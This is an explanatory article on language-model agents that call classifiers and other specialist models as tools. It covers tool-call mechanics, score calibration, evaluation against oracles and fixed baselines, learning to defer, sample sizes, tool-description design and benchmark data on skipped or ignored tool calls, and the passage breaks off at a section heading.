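# Language-model agents that call classifiers and other specialist models as tools

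## How a language-model agent calls a classifier

A language-model agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task step by step. It writes out an action, receives the result and acts again until it has an answer. Many of these actions are calls to tools, which are pieces of software outside the language model, such as a web search, a calculator or a database query. A tool can also be another trained model. An agent that answers questions about medical images may call a neural network that only reads chest X-rays, and a biology agent may call AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. These are specialist models, meaning models trained for one narrow task or domain. A classifier is a specialist model that returns a label, or a score for each of several possible labels, such as pneumonia or a broken rib.

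Calling a specialist model is appealing because it divides the work between the model and the agent. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents and biological models fit together, uses AlphaFold as an example. An agent that only combines other software cannot predict the structure of an uncharacterised protein. Once AlphaFold has predicted it, an agent can put together the multistep work of comparing that structure with known ones and planning follow-up experiments.

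An agent's backbone is the language model itself, without its tools. The harness is the ordinary software around the backbone, which runs the loop, passes text to and from the backbone, and carries out any requests in the backbone's output.

### One call from start to finish

The language model produces text and cannot run anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for Claude developers, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs look like, and the model determines when and how to call them. The model writes a structured request, and the developer's code executes it and returns the result to the model.

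*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a set of chest X-ray tools. One of them runs an image-recognition network that scores an image for 18 findings, including pneumonia, fractures and effusion (fluid around the lungs). Before any question arrives, the harness puts a description of this tool into GPT-4o's prompt. According to a copy of the tool's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, GPT-4o learns only the tool's name, its one input (the path to a JPG or PNG file), the list of findings, and that the output gives their "predicted probabilities (0 to 1)". The description leaves out which X-rays the network was trained on and how often it is wrong.

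In an example from Fallahpour and colleagues, a user asks the agent to mark the main disease on an X-ray. The backbone first writes that it needs a diagnosis, then writes a request in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data: `{"tool": "chest_xray_classifier", "image_path": ...}`. The harness picks up the request and runs the tool's code, which loads the image, crops it, feeds it to the network and pairs the network's 18 numbers with the names of the findings. The harness adds the tool's output, called the return, to the backbone's context, the text that the backbone reads before it writes the next step. Here the return lists effusion at 95%, atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) at 86%, and other findings. The backbone identifies effusion as the most probable disease, calls a second model that locates a phrase in an image, gets back the coordinates of a box, and has another tool draw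 it. It then answers that the X-ray shows clear signs of pleural effusion, without mentioning atelectasis.

The loop stops there because the backbone wrote an answer instead of another request. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, describes the same cycle and adds two practical points. Tool definitions sit in the prompt, so they use up context and cost money. By default the model chooses whether to call a tool, but a developer can force or forbid a call.

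### What a score of 95% means

A classifier outputs a numerical score, but users often want a yes or no, so someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. Scores are calibrated when they match how often cases are actually positive, so that about 80% of cases scored 0.8 are positive. A classifier can have a sensible threshold and badly calibrated scores, and the X-ray network is an example of how easily a reader can mistake one for the other.

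The network comes from an open-source library that *TorchXRayVision* (2021) documents. For each disease, the library's developers chose a raw-score cut-off, *opt*, to separate sick from healthy. It is the score at which the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by the widest margin on held-out images. A raw score *x* at or below *opt* becomes *x* / (2·*opt*), and a score above it becomes 1 − (1 − *x*) / (2·(1 − *opt*)). The cut-off for every disease therefore becomes 0.5, so a user can apply the same threshold to all of them.

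That is convenient, but it moves the scores away from the actual frequency of disease. If the raw scores are calibrated and *opt* for some disease is 0.1, an image with a 10% chance of showing the disease scores 0.5, and one with a 28% chance scores 0.6. The ranking of diseases can also change, because each has its own cut-off. A 20% chance of a disease whose *opt* is 0.05 becomes 0.58, while a 45% chance of a disease whose *opt* is 0.5 stays at 0.45. The developers call the result calibrated, and the tool description calls it a probability. If the tool returns "effusion 95%, atelectasis 86%", the backbone may well be right to conclude that effusion is more probable, but these scores only show that both findings are far above their cut-offs.

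### Two ways of calling

The X-ray classifier above is a dedicated tool. The developer has decided in advance what goes in, how the code prepares it and what comes out. The backbone supplies the inputs according to the tool's *schema*, a machine-readable specification of its inputs and outputs. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (2026) argues for tools with strict schemas because a valid call then runs the same procedure every time, whichever language model made it. Many such tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024. A developer who wraps a model once as an MCP tool can offer it to any compatible agent.

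The alternative is to give the agent a command line and let it write the code. Instead of a tool for classifying X-rays, the agent gets a folder with a model's files or a library to install. The backbone reads the instructions, writes a script that loads the model, prepares the input and prints the scores, and has the harness run it. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents worked in a sandbox (an isolated workspace) that held several specialist models, including AstroCLIP for astronomy and DNABERT-2 and RiNALMo for genomics. Each model came with a README file, and most of the models were decoys for any given task.

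An agent that writes its own script can run the model on a thousand cases at once, or study the model before relying on it. *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026) describes an agent that queries a specialist model, UNICON, many times on example data, works out a prediction procedure from the results, and applies that procedure to the test data, all without changing UNICON's weights. This would be hard to do with a tool that takes one image path per call.

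When the backbone writes its own script, it must get right every detail that a tool's developer would otherwise have settled. For example, the X-ray library expects pixel values between −1024 and 1024, scaled from the range that the file format allows rather than from the darkest and brightest pixels in the particular image. A script that scales them wrongly can still run and print 18 plausible numbers.

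Token use and familiarity, however, favour the command line. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) points out that an MCP agent resends its whole tool catalogue with each request, so a task of twenty exchanges sends it twenty times, whereas a command-line agent sends one schema however many programs it runs. The paper also relays the argument that every current model has been exposed to the command line through manuals, tutorials and decades of questions and answers, while tool schemas are recent and enter mainly in the later stages of training.

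In both cases the language model reads the specialist model's output as text. Cai and colleagues also describe ways to combine the two models that don't involve a tool call, such as feeding a DNA model's internal representation of a sequence directly into the language model, or having the specialist model score the language model's answers during training.

### A return that can be wrong

Even a good classifier that is working as intended mislabels some share of its cases, and it returns the wrong labels in the same format as the right ones. A calculator, by contrast, always returns 35 for 27 + 4 × 2, and a database returns the record it holds, though that record may be stale or mistaken. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents carry faulty results from search engines and code tools into their final answers.

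That share also depends on the input. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave an agent a graph neural network, a classifier that looks at an item together with the items linked to it. It sorted research papers into 40 subject areas, using a citation network of 169,000 papers. They trained and froze the classifier before the agent could call it, then grouped the test papers by how many of their neighbours in the network belonged to the same subject. The classifier was right 71% of the time where at least 70% of the neighbours matched, 44% in the middle group, and 30% where fewer than 30% matched. These are averages over five runs, each with a newly trained classifier and 50 papers per group, and the standard errors are 3 to 5 points, so the differences are not just noise. The agent never saw the grouping, which depends on the true labels, so the tool looked the same to it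 in all three groups.

Cai and colleagues use the term "knowledge boundary" for the range of inputs, tasks and conditions over which a model's output is reliable. They argue that an agent that relies on a model's output is also limited by that model's knowledge boundary. Few tool descriptions specify the knowledge boundary of the model they describe.

### Whether to call, how to call, what to make of the return

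An agent with a classifier among its tools makes three decisions, and it can go wrong at any of them.

The agent first has to decide whether to call a classifier. Some of the tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* are multiple-choice astronomy questions that the backbone can answer directly, and the astronomy models in the sandbox are of no use for them. If the agent does make a call, it has to choose the model, the input and how to prepare that input. Once the result is in its context, it has to decide whether to adopt the label, check it against other evidence or set it aside.

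Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments are separate skills. Mangal, Mak and colleagues (2024), in *Coalitions of Large Language Models Increase the Robustness of AI Agents*, tested small open models, now well out of date, on 114 requests that needed online services. A model tuned for tool use chose the right services more often than a mix of untuned models did (85.4% against 75.7%). The mix was better at filling in the arguments (61.3% against 57.3%) and did better on the two steps combined (58.6% against 48.2%). The last step was to write up what the services had returned, which the models had no reason to doubt. A classifier's output can be wrong, so an agent that calls one also has to judge how far to trust the result.

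An experiment can also require the agent to call its tools in order to study how it uses their output. Wang and Vemuri instructed their agent to consult its tools before answering. With the largest of the four backbones they tried, its answers matched the classifier's at least 97.6% of the time in each group. Because of the instruction, this finding concerns only what the agent does after the call.

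A correct final answer is weak evidence that the agent used the tool's output correctly. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that had to interpret a DNA variant in a region linked to LDL cholesterol. The agent named the gene SORT1, which laboratory experiments support, and cited a score from AlphaGenome, a model that predicts gene activity from DNA sequence. But AlphaGenome had given two other genes higher scores, so the agent's correct answer did not follow from the scores.

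### What "without specific training" means

Researchers often report what an agent does with a specialist model "without specific training", or zero-shot, but every current backbone model has already had some practice using tools. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes those two models as trained to use tools within their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. For a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic publishes fixed tool schemas and has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas. Anthropic says Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it would with a custom tool that does the same job.

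An X-ray classifier is a custom tool, so untrained use means that the backbone has had general tool-use training but no training with that specialist model. In MedRAX, for example, adding a tool requires only a class definition, a short piece of code that specifies the tool's inputs, outputs and capabilities. Fallahpour and colleagues report that an earlier medical agent, MMedAgent, needs retraining to use new tools.

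General training probably helps unevenly across the three decisions. A coding agent calls the classifier through the command line, which its backbone has been trained extensively to use, even though the classifier itself is new to it. That training should help the backbone decide how to call the classifier, but there is less reason to expect it to help much with interpreting the result. A failed command prints an error message, and a backbone can learn from thousands of these when to try again, whereas a classifier that mislabels an X-ray returns a score that looks like any other. To improve on this, developers can train the backbone with the classifier itself, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and behaviour that scores better becomes more likely.

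### From Toolformer to Machine Learning as a Tool

Language models have called other models as tools, both with and without training to do so, since at least early 2023. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call five tools. They had the model insert candidate calls into ordinary text, then executed the calls. They kept a call only if seeing it with its result reduced the model's error in predicting the text that followed by at least a set amount, compared with seeing no call or the call without its result, whichever gave the lower error. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls in place. Two of the five tools were trained models, one for answering factual questions and one for translation, and the translation tool used a small classifier to detect the source language.

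A month later, in *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) used prompting instead of training. They prompted ChatGPT to split a user's request into subtasks, such as image classification or object detection, and to pick a Hugging Face model for each by reading the models' descriptions. Thousands of descriptions would not fit into a prompt, so their software first filtered models by task type and showed ChatGPT only the most downloaded. After the software had run the chosen models, they prompted ChatGPT to summarise the results.

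In *Machine Learning as a Tool (MLAT)*, Chen and Bibi (2026) name and formally define the pattern and apply it in a much smaller system, PitchCraft, which writes sales proposals for their own agency. The agent holds some context *z*, such as a transcript and research notes, and extracts a list of features *x* = φ(*z*), where φ follows a schema. The tool computes a prediction *ŷ* = f(*x*) with the trained model f, and the agent reasons about *ŷ* together with *z*. In PitchCraft, one agent reads the transcript of a call with a prospective client and looks up the company. A second agent turns the findings into six inputs, calls a pricing model made of many small decision trees, and drafts the proposal. Because the tool returns a price, it is a specialist model but not strictly a classifier.

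The pricing model's dataset had only 70 records, 40 from real deals and 30 that a language model generated and the authors checked by hand. On 14 held-out records, the model's average error was $3,688, or about 23% of the mean price. Two of its six inputs are ratings from 1 to 5 that a language model assigns for the urgency of the client's need and the difficulty of the integration. Removing the difficulty rating lowers the share of price variation that the pricing model explains in cross-validation from 0.82 to 0.60. The agent may also adjust the predicted price. In the paper's example, the pricing model predicts $16,200 and the agent recommends $18,000.

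Chen and Bibi count this adjustment as a main benefit of the pattern, but they did not measure whether the adjusted prices were better than the predicted ones. The tool returns no calibrated uncertainty to help the agent judge how far to trust a price, which they list as a limitation. They define the pattern by the agent's freedom to decide whether to call the tool, but the agent has little such freedom here because every proposal needs a price. Drafting time fell from more than three hours to under ten minutes with the whole pipeline, and they did not measure the pricing tool's contribution separately.

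Chen and Bibi also report that they found no published examples, in framework documentation or recent surveys, of pre-trained statistical models registered as tools that an agent can call. Read broadly, this is mistaken. MedRAX had offered a trained X-ray classifier as a tool a year earlier, and it runs on LangChain, one of the frameworks whose documentation they searched. *RadAgents* (2025), another chest X-ray agent, offers a classifier from the same library as MedRAX's, and HuggingGPT was calling image classifiers in 2023. The claim holds up better if it is limited to models for tabular data, such as spreadsheets, because Chen and Bibi's examples are all of that kind and none of these earlier systems depends on one.

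## Measuring what the classifier could add and what the agent does with it

To isolate a specialist model's contribution, an evaluator has to run several systems on the same cases and compare their scores. Chen and Bibi did not isolate the contribution of their pricing model.

### Five sets of answers to the same cases

The evaluation compares the agent that can call the classifier with the backbone language model without tools, the classifier on its own, and a fixed combination that merges their answers by a rule the evaluator sets in advance. It also includes a perfect chooser, often called an oracle, which is a calculation that uses the true labels and counts a case as solved whenever any of the available answers was right. Nobody can deploy the oracle because it needs the true labels, but it shows how much better choices among the existing answers could improve the results.

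The agents being compared also need equal resources. Wang and Vemuri allowed each agent 5,000 tokens and six tool calls per research paper, whichever tools it had, so a larger budget could not explain a better score.

A fixed combination of the tools is an easy comparison to leave out, but it shows whether the system needs an agent at all. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, compare several such rules with an agent that calls six chest X-ray models. A majority vote takes the label that most models return. Because six votes can split evenly, they ran the vote once with ties counted as negative and once with ties counted as positive. Logistic regression learns a weight for each model's score from labelled cases and converts the weighted sum into a probability. A best-tool-per-pathology rule uses a single model for all questions about a given pathology, perhaps one for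 fractures and another for effusion.

A vote between the backbone and a single classifier is useless because every disagreement is a tie. The evaluator can instead fit a logistic regression to the classifier's score and the backbone's stated confidence, or choose which of the two to use for each category.

Voting is also a weak baseline when the voters differ in quality. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) pooled three language models' verdicts on compliance with accounting standards. The majority vote had a weighted F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) of 0.671, below the best single model's 0.713. A small classifier trained to combine the models reached 0.817.

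A fixed rule can also replace only the agent's final verdict. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026), an agent gathered evidence on 397 accounts and gave a verdict on each. Replacing its verdicts with those of a learned rule that used the same evidence removed 97 of the agent's 138 false alarms but also lost 13 true detections. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, rose from 0.295 to 0.435. Without this comparison, an evaluator could easily have blamed the evidence for errors the agent made in its verdicts.

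### One hundred cases

Suppose a backbone and an X-ray classifier answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 60, only the classifier on 20, only the backbone on 10, and neither on 10. The classifier alone scores 80 and the backbone alone scores 70. A perfect chooser, which always picks the right answer when only one of the two is right, scores 90.

The agent has a choice only in those 30 disputed cases, because the backbone and the classifier give the same answer on the other 70. An agent that settles the disputed cases by tossing a coin gets about 15 of them right and scores 75, five points below the classifier. To beat the classifier, it must choose correctly in more than 20 of the 30, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. An agent can therefore weigh the evidence somewhat better than chance and still do worse than one that copies the classifier.

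Beating the classifier may not be enough either, because a simple rule might do as well as the agent. Suppose 11 of the disputed cases concern fractures, and the backbone is right on 8 of them. A rule that uses the backbone for fractures and the classifier for everything else gets 8 + 17 = 25 disputed cases right and scores 85. An agent that scores 84 does worse than this one-line rule.

### What each measure can and cannot show

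Let *B*, *C*, *A* and *O* be the accuracy of the backbone, the classifier, the agent and the perfect chooser.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Oracle gap | *O* − *A* |
| Gap between the best single source and the perfect chooser | *O* − max(*B*, *C*) |
| Share of the backbone-to-specialist gap closed | (*A* − *B*) / (*C* − *B*) |
| Agreement | cases where the agent's answer matches the classifier's ÷ all cases |
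| Adoption rate | wrong returns that end up in the final answer ÷ wrong returns the agent saw |
| Override rate | the adoption rate on cases the backbone gets right without the tool |

Here is how five agents would perform on the 100 cases. The last two both follow the classifier on 22 of the 30 disputed cases, but not the same 22.

| Agent | Score | Agreement | Adoption rate | Override rate | Oracle gap | Share closed |
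|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the classifier | 70 | 70% | 50% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin on disputed cases | 75 | 85% | 75% | 50% | 15 | 0.5 |
| Copies the classifier | 80 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| Follows it on 22, right in 15 | 78 | 92% | 85% | 70% | 12 | 0.8 |
| Follows it on 22, right in 18 | 84 | 92% | 70% | 40% | 6 | 1.4 |

The gap between the best single source and the perfect chooser is 10 points in every row because it depends only on the backbone and the classifier. An evaluator can compute it before building any agent, and if it is close to zero, choosing between the two sources cannot add much. The measure is older than language models and is used in algorithm selection, where researchers pick a solver for each instance of a computing problem. They compare the single best solver with a "virtual best solver". *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and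 2017* (2018) explains that the organisers scored entrants by how much of that gap they closed.

The oracle gap adds the agent's losses to that figure. In Wang and Vemuri's version, it cannot be negative because the agent's answer is one the chooser may pick. If an evaluator leaves the agent's answer out of the choices, an agent can outscore the chooser. For example, when there are more than two possible labels, the agent may combine two wrong answers with other evidence and find the right label.

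*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* introduces the share of the gap closed and defines it only where the specialist beats the backbone. On that benchmark's astronomy questions, the backbone alone scored 0.967 and the specialist 0.671, so an agent that copied the specialist would have had a share of 1 but scored about 0.30 lower than the backbone alone. The share can also be misleadingly high when the backbone scores very poorly. One task was to estimate the redshift of galaxies, scored by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always giving the average. The backbone scored −2.701, the specialist 0.753 and the agents −0.109 on average. The agents had closed 75% of the gap but still did worse than always giving the average. These scores cover only the runs that finished, so the completion rate should be reported with them.

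High agreement with the classifier would not have been a fault if the backbone had been right only where the classifier was also right, because copying would then have been the best policy. Agreement can also occur without reliance, and even the agent that ignores the classifier matches it on 70% of cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this second problem by counting only the cases where the two recommendations differ. The paper is about people who take advice from AI, but its definition also works for agents if the backbone's unaided answer replaces the person's. On this measure, reliance is 0% for the agent that ignores the classifier, 100% for the copying agent, and 73% for each of the last two agents in the table.

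Guo and colleagues then divide the lost score into reliance loss, which comes from following the advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. At a reliance of 22 in 30, a perfect judge of cases would score 88, two points below the perfect chooser, so the last two agents each have a reliance loss of two points. The rest of their loss is discrimination loss, which is 10 points for the agent that scores 78 and 4 points for the one that scores 84. All 10 points the copying agent loses come from relying too much. The two kinds of loss need different remedies, and the 92% agreement figure cannot be used to distinguish them.

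The adoption rate can mislead as well. The agent that never reads a return still "adopts" half of the wrong ones, because the backbone makes the same mistakes. An agent may also have good reason to believe a tool about something the backbone doesn't know. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* therefore also reports the override rate, which is limited to items the model knows, meaning those it gets right in at least two of three attempts without the tool. But both rates cover only wrong returns. Copying the classifier gives the worst possible override rate, yet it scores ten points higher than ignoring the classifier, which gives a perfect override rate of zero and the lowest score in the table. Both rates should therefore be reported with a measure of how often the agent uses the right returns.

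An experiment that gives the agent a false tool output in every case shows how easily a tool can mislead the agent, but not how much accuracy the agent would lose in real use. That loss depends on how often the real tool is wrong where the backbone is right, which in the example is 10 cases in 100.

Both rates are also calculated with hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the advice turned out to be correct, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the adviser could be expected to do better than the decision-maker on that case. An agent that follows a classifier with a 95% chance of being right makes a good decision even if the classifier turns out to be wrong.

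### Why part of the gap may be out of reach

A deployed agent has the image, the classifier's score and its own reasoning, but not the true label. If all 30 disputed cases looked alike on that evidence, the best possible policy would be to side with the classifier every time, which would give the wrong answer on the 10 cases that only the backbone got right.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, distinguish three levels of performance, from lowest to highest: the best single source, the best possible rule using a given signal, and a perfect chooser. They tested routers, programs that read a question and pick a language model to answer it, on eight small models and four benchmarks. The perfect chooser beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gap. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that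 21 routing methods levelled off at similar accuracies, far below that of a perfect chooser. It suggests that routers may need evidence from an attempt at the task, such as partial outputs or the confidence of a first answer.

An agent that has called its classifier has some of that evidence and should do better than a router that sees only the question, but it is unlikely to recover the whole gap. Wang and Vemuri estimate that four features available at test time, including the graph classifier's confidence, would recover between a sixth and a third of their gap. Shihab and colleagues point out, though, that a failed chooser proves only that the methods tried could not extract the information, which may still be there.

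In Gan and colleagues' formula for the gap, the upper end is the best that any rule could do given the image, the question and the tools' outputs. The oracle accuracy they plot is a different quantity, because it is calculated from the true answers.

Part of a measured gap can also be luck, because language models usually sample their answers, so the same model may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, choosing one model in advance succeeds 50% of the time, while seeing both answers and picking a correct one whenever there is one succeeds 75% of the time. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, calculated this excess from 30 stored answers per question by each of 11 open models and found 0.4, 3.5 and 5.1 points on three benchmarks.

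Under Chen's formula, the excess is zero when the chooser picks between one sampled backbone answer and the answer of one frozen classifier. When the classifier is right, the chooser doesn't need a lucky sample from the backbone, and when the classifier is wrong, only the backbone can be right. The excess can return when the chooser picks among several sampled answers, as in Wang and Vemuri's study.

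Choosing and scoring on the same data can make the gap look too large or too small. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) picked the best number of attempts for each science problem and then scored that choice on the same attempts, which overstated the possible gain by an estimated 4 to 5 points. Picking the best single model on the test set makes the gap above it look too small, because that model's score is partly luck. Shihab and colleagues picked the best model on the same sample they used to score it, but they widened their confidence intervals to allow for that choice, and the gap stayed above zero on all four benchmarks.

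### Learning to defer

Research on learning to defer has studied nearly the same choice since before agents called classifiers. In the usual version a model either labels a case itself or hands it to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use a classifier *h* and a "rejector" *r*, which is 1 when the system hands over the case *x* and 0 when it does not. With *y* the true label and *m* the expert's answer, the system's error rate is

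*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The rule that minimises it is to defer exactly when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max over labels *k* of P(*y* = *k* | *x*).

The model should hand a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right about it as the model's own best guess. In an agent, the backbone takes the place of the model and the specialist that of the expert.

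The rule compares the sources' chances of being right on a particular case, so average accuracy is not enough to apply it. For example, Wang and Vemuri's graph classifier was far more accurate on some groups of papers than on others. An agent that knows only the averages can do no better than always using the more accurate source, which scores 80 on the 100 cases.

Mozannar and Sontag's rejector decides whether to defer before the expert has answered, just as an agent decides whether to call a classifier before seeing its output. Once the classifier has returned a label and a score, the agent can take both into account, as Guo and colleagues assume their ideal decision-maker does. Calls also take time and money. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by adding a penalty to each deferral, so deferring is worthwhile only if the expert is better by some margin.

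Their training method adds "defer" to the list of labels and rewards deferring only on training cases that the expert got right. They also show why it helps to train the model with the expert in view. If the expert labels a larger group of cases perfectly and a simple model could learn a smaller group, a simple model trained on all the cases fits neither group well. Trained together with the rejector, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. A backbone trained before the classifier was attached is in the same position as the model trained on all the cases, which is one argument for training the agent with its tool.

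The expert's reliability may also change. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The optimal rule for deferring stays the same, except that the expert's chance of being right now depends on the time. Their system estimates that chance from the expert's recent right and wrong answers, which it sees only for cases it handed over. A frozen classifier doesn't tire, but an agent that calls one also has no record of its mistakes unless someone later supplies the true labels.

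### How many cases a small difference needs

Differences between these systems are often a few points, and small test sets cannot show them reliably. The standard test for two systems on the same cases is McNemar's, which uses only the cases that one system gets right and the other wrong. Let *d* be the share of such cases and *δ* the true difference in accuracy. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for the number of cases, which for right-or-wrong answers amounts to

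*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² · (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Take the agent that scored 84 against the classifier's 80. It departed from the classifier on eight disputed cases, gaining six and losing two, so *d* is 0.08 and *δ* is 0.04. The formula gives 385 cases. On the original 100, a split at least as lopsided as six to two would arise by chance 29% of the time. The number grows quickly as the systems differ on more cases or the difference shrinks:

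| Share of cases where only one system is right | Cases for a 4-point difference | Cases for a 3-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 385 | 690 |
| 15% | 728 | 1,301 |
| 30% | 1,464 | 2,609 |

Comparing an agent with its classifier therefore takes fewer test cases when the agent mostly copies the classifier. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about video question answering, where a 3-point gain between two systems that rarely differed was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain between two that often did. The agent that scored 84 differs from the backbone on 22 of every 100 cases, but it is 14 points ahead, so about 80 cases are enough for that comparison.

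Testing the two systems on separate sets of cases loses this advantage. Distinguishing 84% from 80% would then take 1,445 cases per system instead of 385 shared ones. Kotawala also warns of a common mistake in calculating sample sizes for shared cases. Distinguishing 65% from 60% takes 1,028 shared cases when the correlation between the two systems' results is 0.3. Reducing a popular calculator's output for separate samples by that correlation gives 515, about half the number needed.

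Running the agent several times on each case also helps, because its answers vary from run to run. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repeats average out only the agent's own variation, so beyond some point only new cases help. Comparing the agent with the backbone, the classifier and the fixed combination also raises the risk of a false positive. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by three, which requires about a third more cases.

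## Getting the agent to choose the right model and run it

Before an agent first calls a specialist model, it has little information about that model beyond what a developer has written. This is the description in the prompt if the model has a dedicated tool, or the README file if the model is in a folder.

### One classifier, two descriptions

The table describes the chest X-ray classifier from MedRAX badly and then well. The error rates in the last row are made-up numbers.

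| Field | Poor | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `analyze_image` | `chest_xray_finding_scores` |
| Purpose | Advanced AI for medical images | Scores one chest X-ray for 18 findings, including pneumonia, fracture and effusion. Use it when a question asks whether one of them is present. Do not use it for CT scans, or to show where a finding is (use `locate_phrase`). |
| Input | `input` (text) | `image_path`: the path to a JPG or PNG file. The tool crops and scales the image itself. |
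| Output | Results | `scores`: one number from 0 to 1 per finding. 0.5 or more counts as positive. The numbers are not probabilities, so do not use them to rank findings. |
| Known limits | (none) | On our own hospital's X-rays it caught 85% of effusions but only 40% of fractures. |

With the poor version, a backbone could pass the tool a CT scan and get back 18 plausible scores. The better version rules this out and corrects the natural assumption that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance. Its last row helps the agent decide, after the call, how much weight to give a low fracture score. MedRAX's description, which omits the limits, falls between the two.

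According to *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026), ambiguous names, overlapping tools, missing argument types and badly formatted outputs can lead an agent to call the wrong tool, skip one it needs or misread a result. Promotional language can also bias its choice. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), all five models that the researchers first tried favoured a tool with promotional text over one with a neutral description. Heavy praise made one small model more likely to choose a tool whose numeric limit was too low for the request (51% of the time, up from 16%), but never led it to choose a tool with the wrong coverage. The paper recommends listing capabilities and limits in structured fields and keeping providers' sales text away from the agent. Model cards and abstracts for published specialist models often contain such text, and pasting it into a tool description introduces the same bias.

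It is hard to tell from reading a tool description whether it will get a model to call the tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave open models a program that answers questions about molecules, such as how many heavy atoms one contains. They put each question in five wordings, none of which mentioned the program. With their first description of the program, Qwen3-8B called it 84% of the time on average, but the rate varied by 43 percentage points between wordings. With a second description, the average was 97% and the rate varied by 7 points. With a third, the rate varied by 34 points. Declaring the program through the model's own tool-calling format, instead of describing it in plain text, brought the rate to 100% for all three models they tried. A builder therefore has to measure how often the model calls the tool across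 several wordings of the same request.

### Calls that agents skip

On the molecule questions, models were much less accurate when they didn't call the program. Its answer was always right, and models that called it answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly. Whether they called it depended partly on the question's wording. Qwen2.5-72B called the program in at most 3% of cases when the wording asked for the answer alone, and in at least 61% under every other wording. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more called it under almost every wording. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the program's output in the prompt, all six models in their main comparison scored between 98% and 100%. If every case needs the classifier, the harness can therefore run it in advance, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether to call it.

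Changing one verb in a request can change whether a model calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), a model often called a tool when asked to write a function but could answer in text when asked to discuss the same function.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) counts skipped calls and other failures in 19 models. Its 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool that returns a different value from the one the model probably remembers, so the final answer shows which value it used. In the other 250, tools are attached but the model should answer directly, for example when a user asks how dollar-cost averaging works. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and reported what it returned in 86.33% of the tasks that needed one.

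| Model | Clean use | Skipped the call | Ignored the return | Added invented data | Called needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
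| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The last column covers the 250 control tasks, which needed no tool, and the others cover the 750 tasks that did. Skipped calls make up most of the failures for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. They include refusals and calls that a model wrote out in its answer but didn't execute. Every model except the two Llama models called a tool in at most 1.61% of the control tasks.

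The system prompt partly explains those low rates. It describes when not to call a tool and lists typical phrasings of questions that don't need one. It also instructs the model to treat every tool result as ground truth and never replace it with a remembered value. This is sensible for a share price, but an agent that followed the same instruction with a classifier that is wrong in one case out of five would copy all of its mistakes.

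### Calls that agents should have skipped

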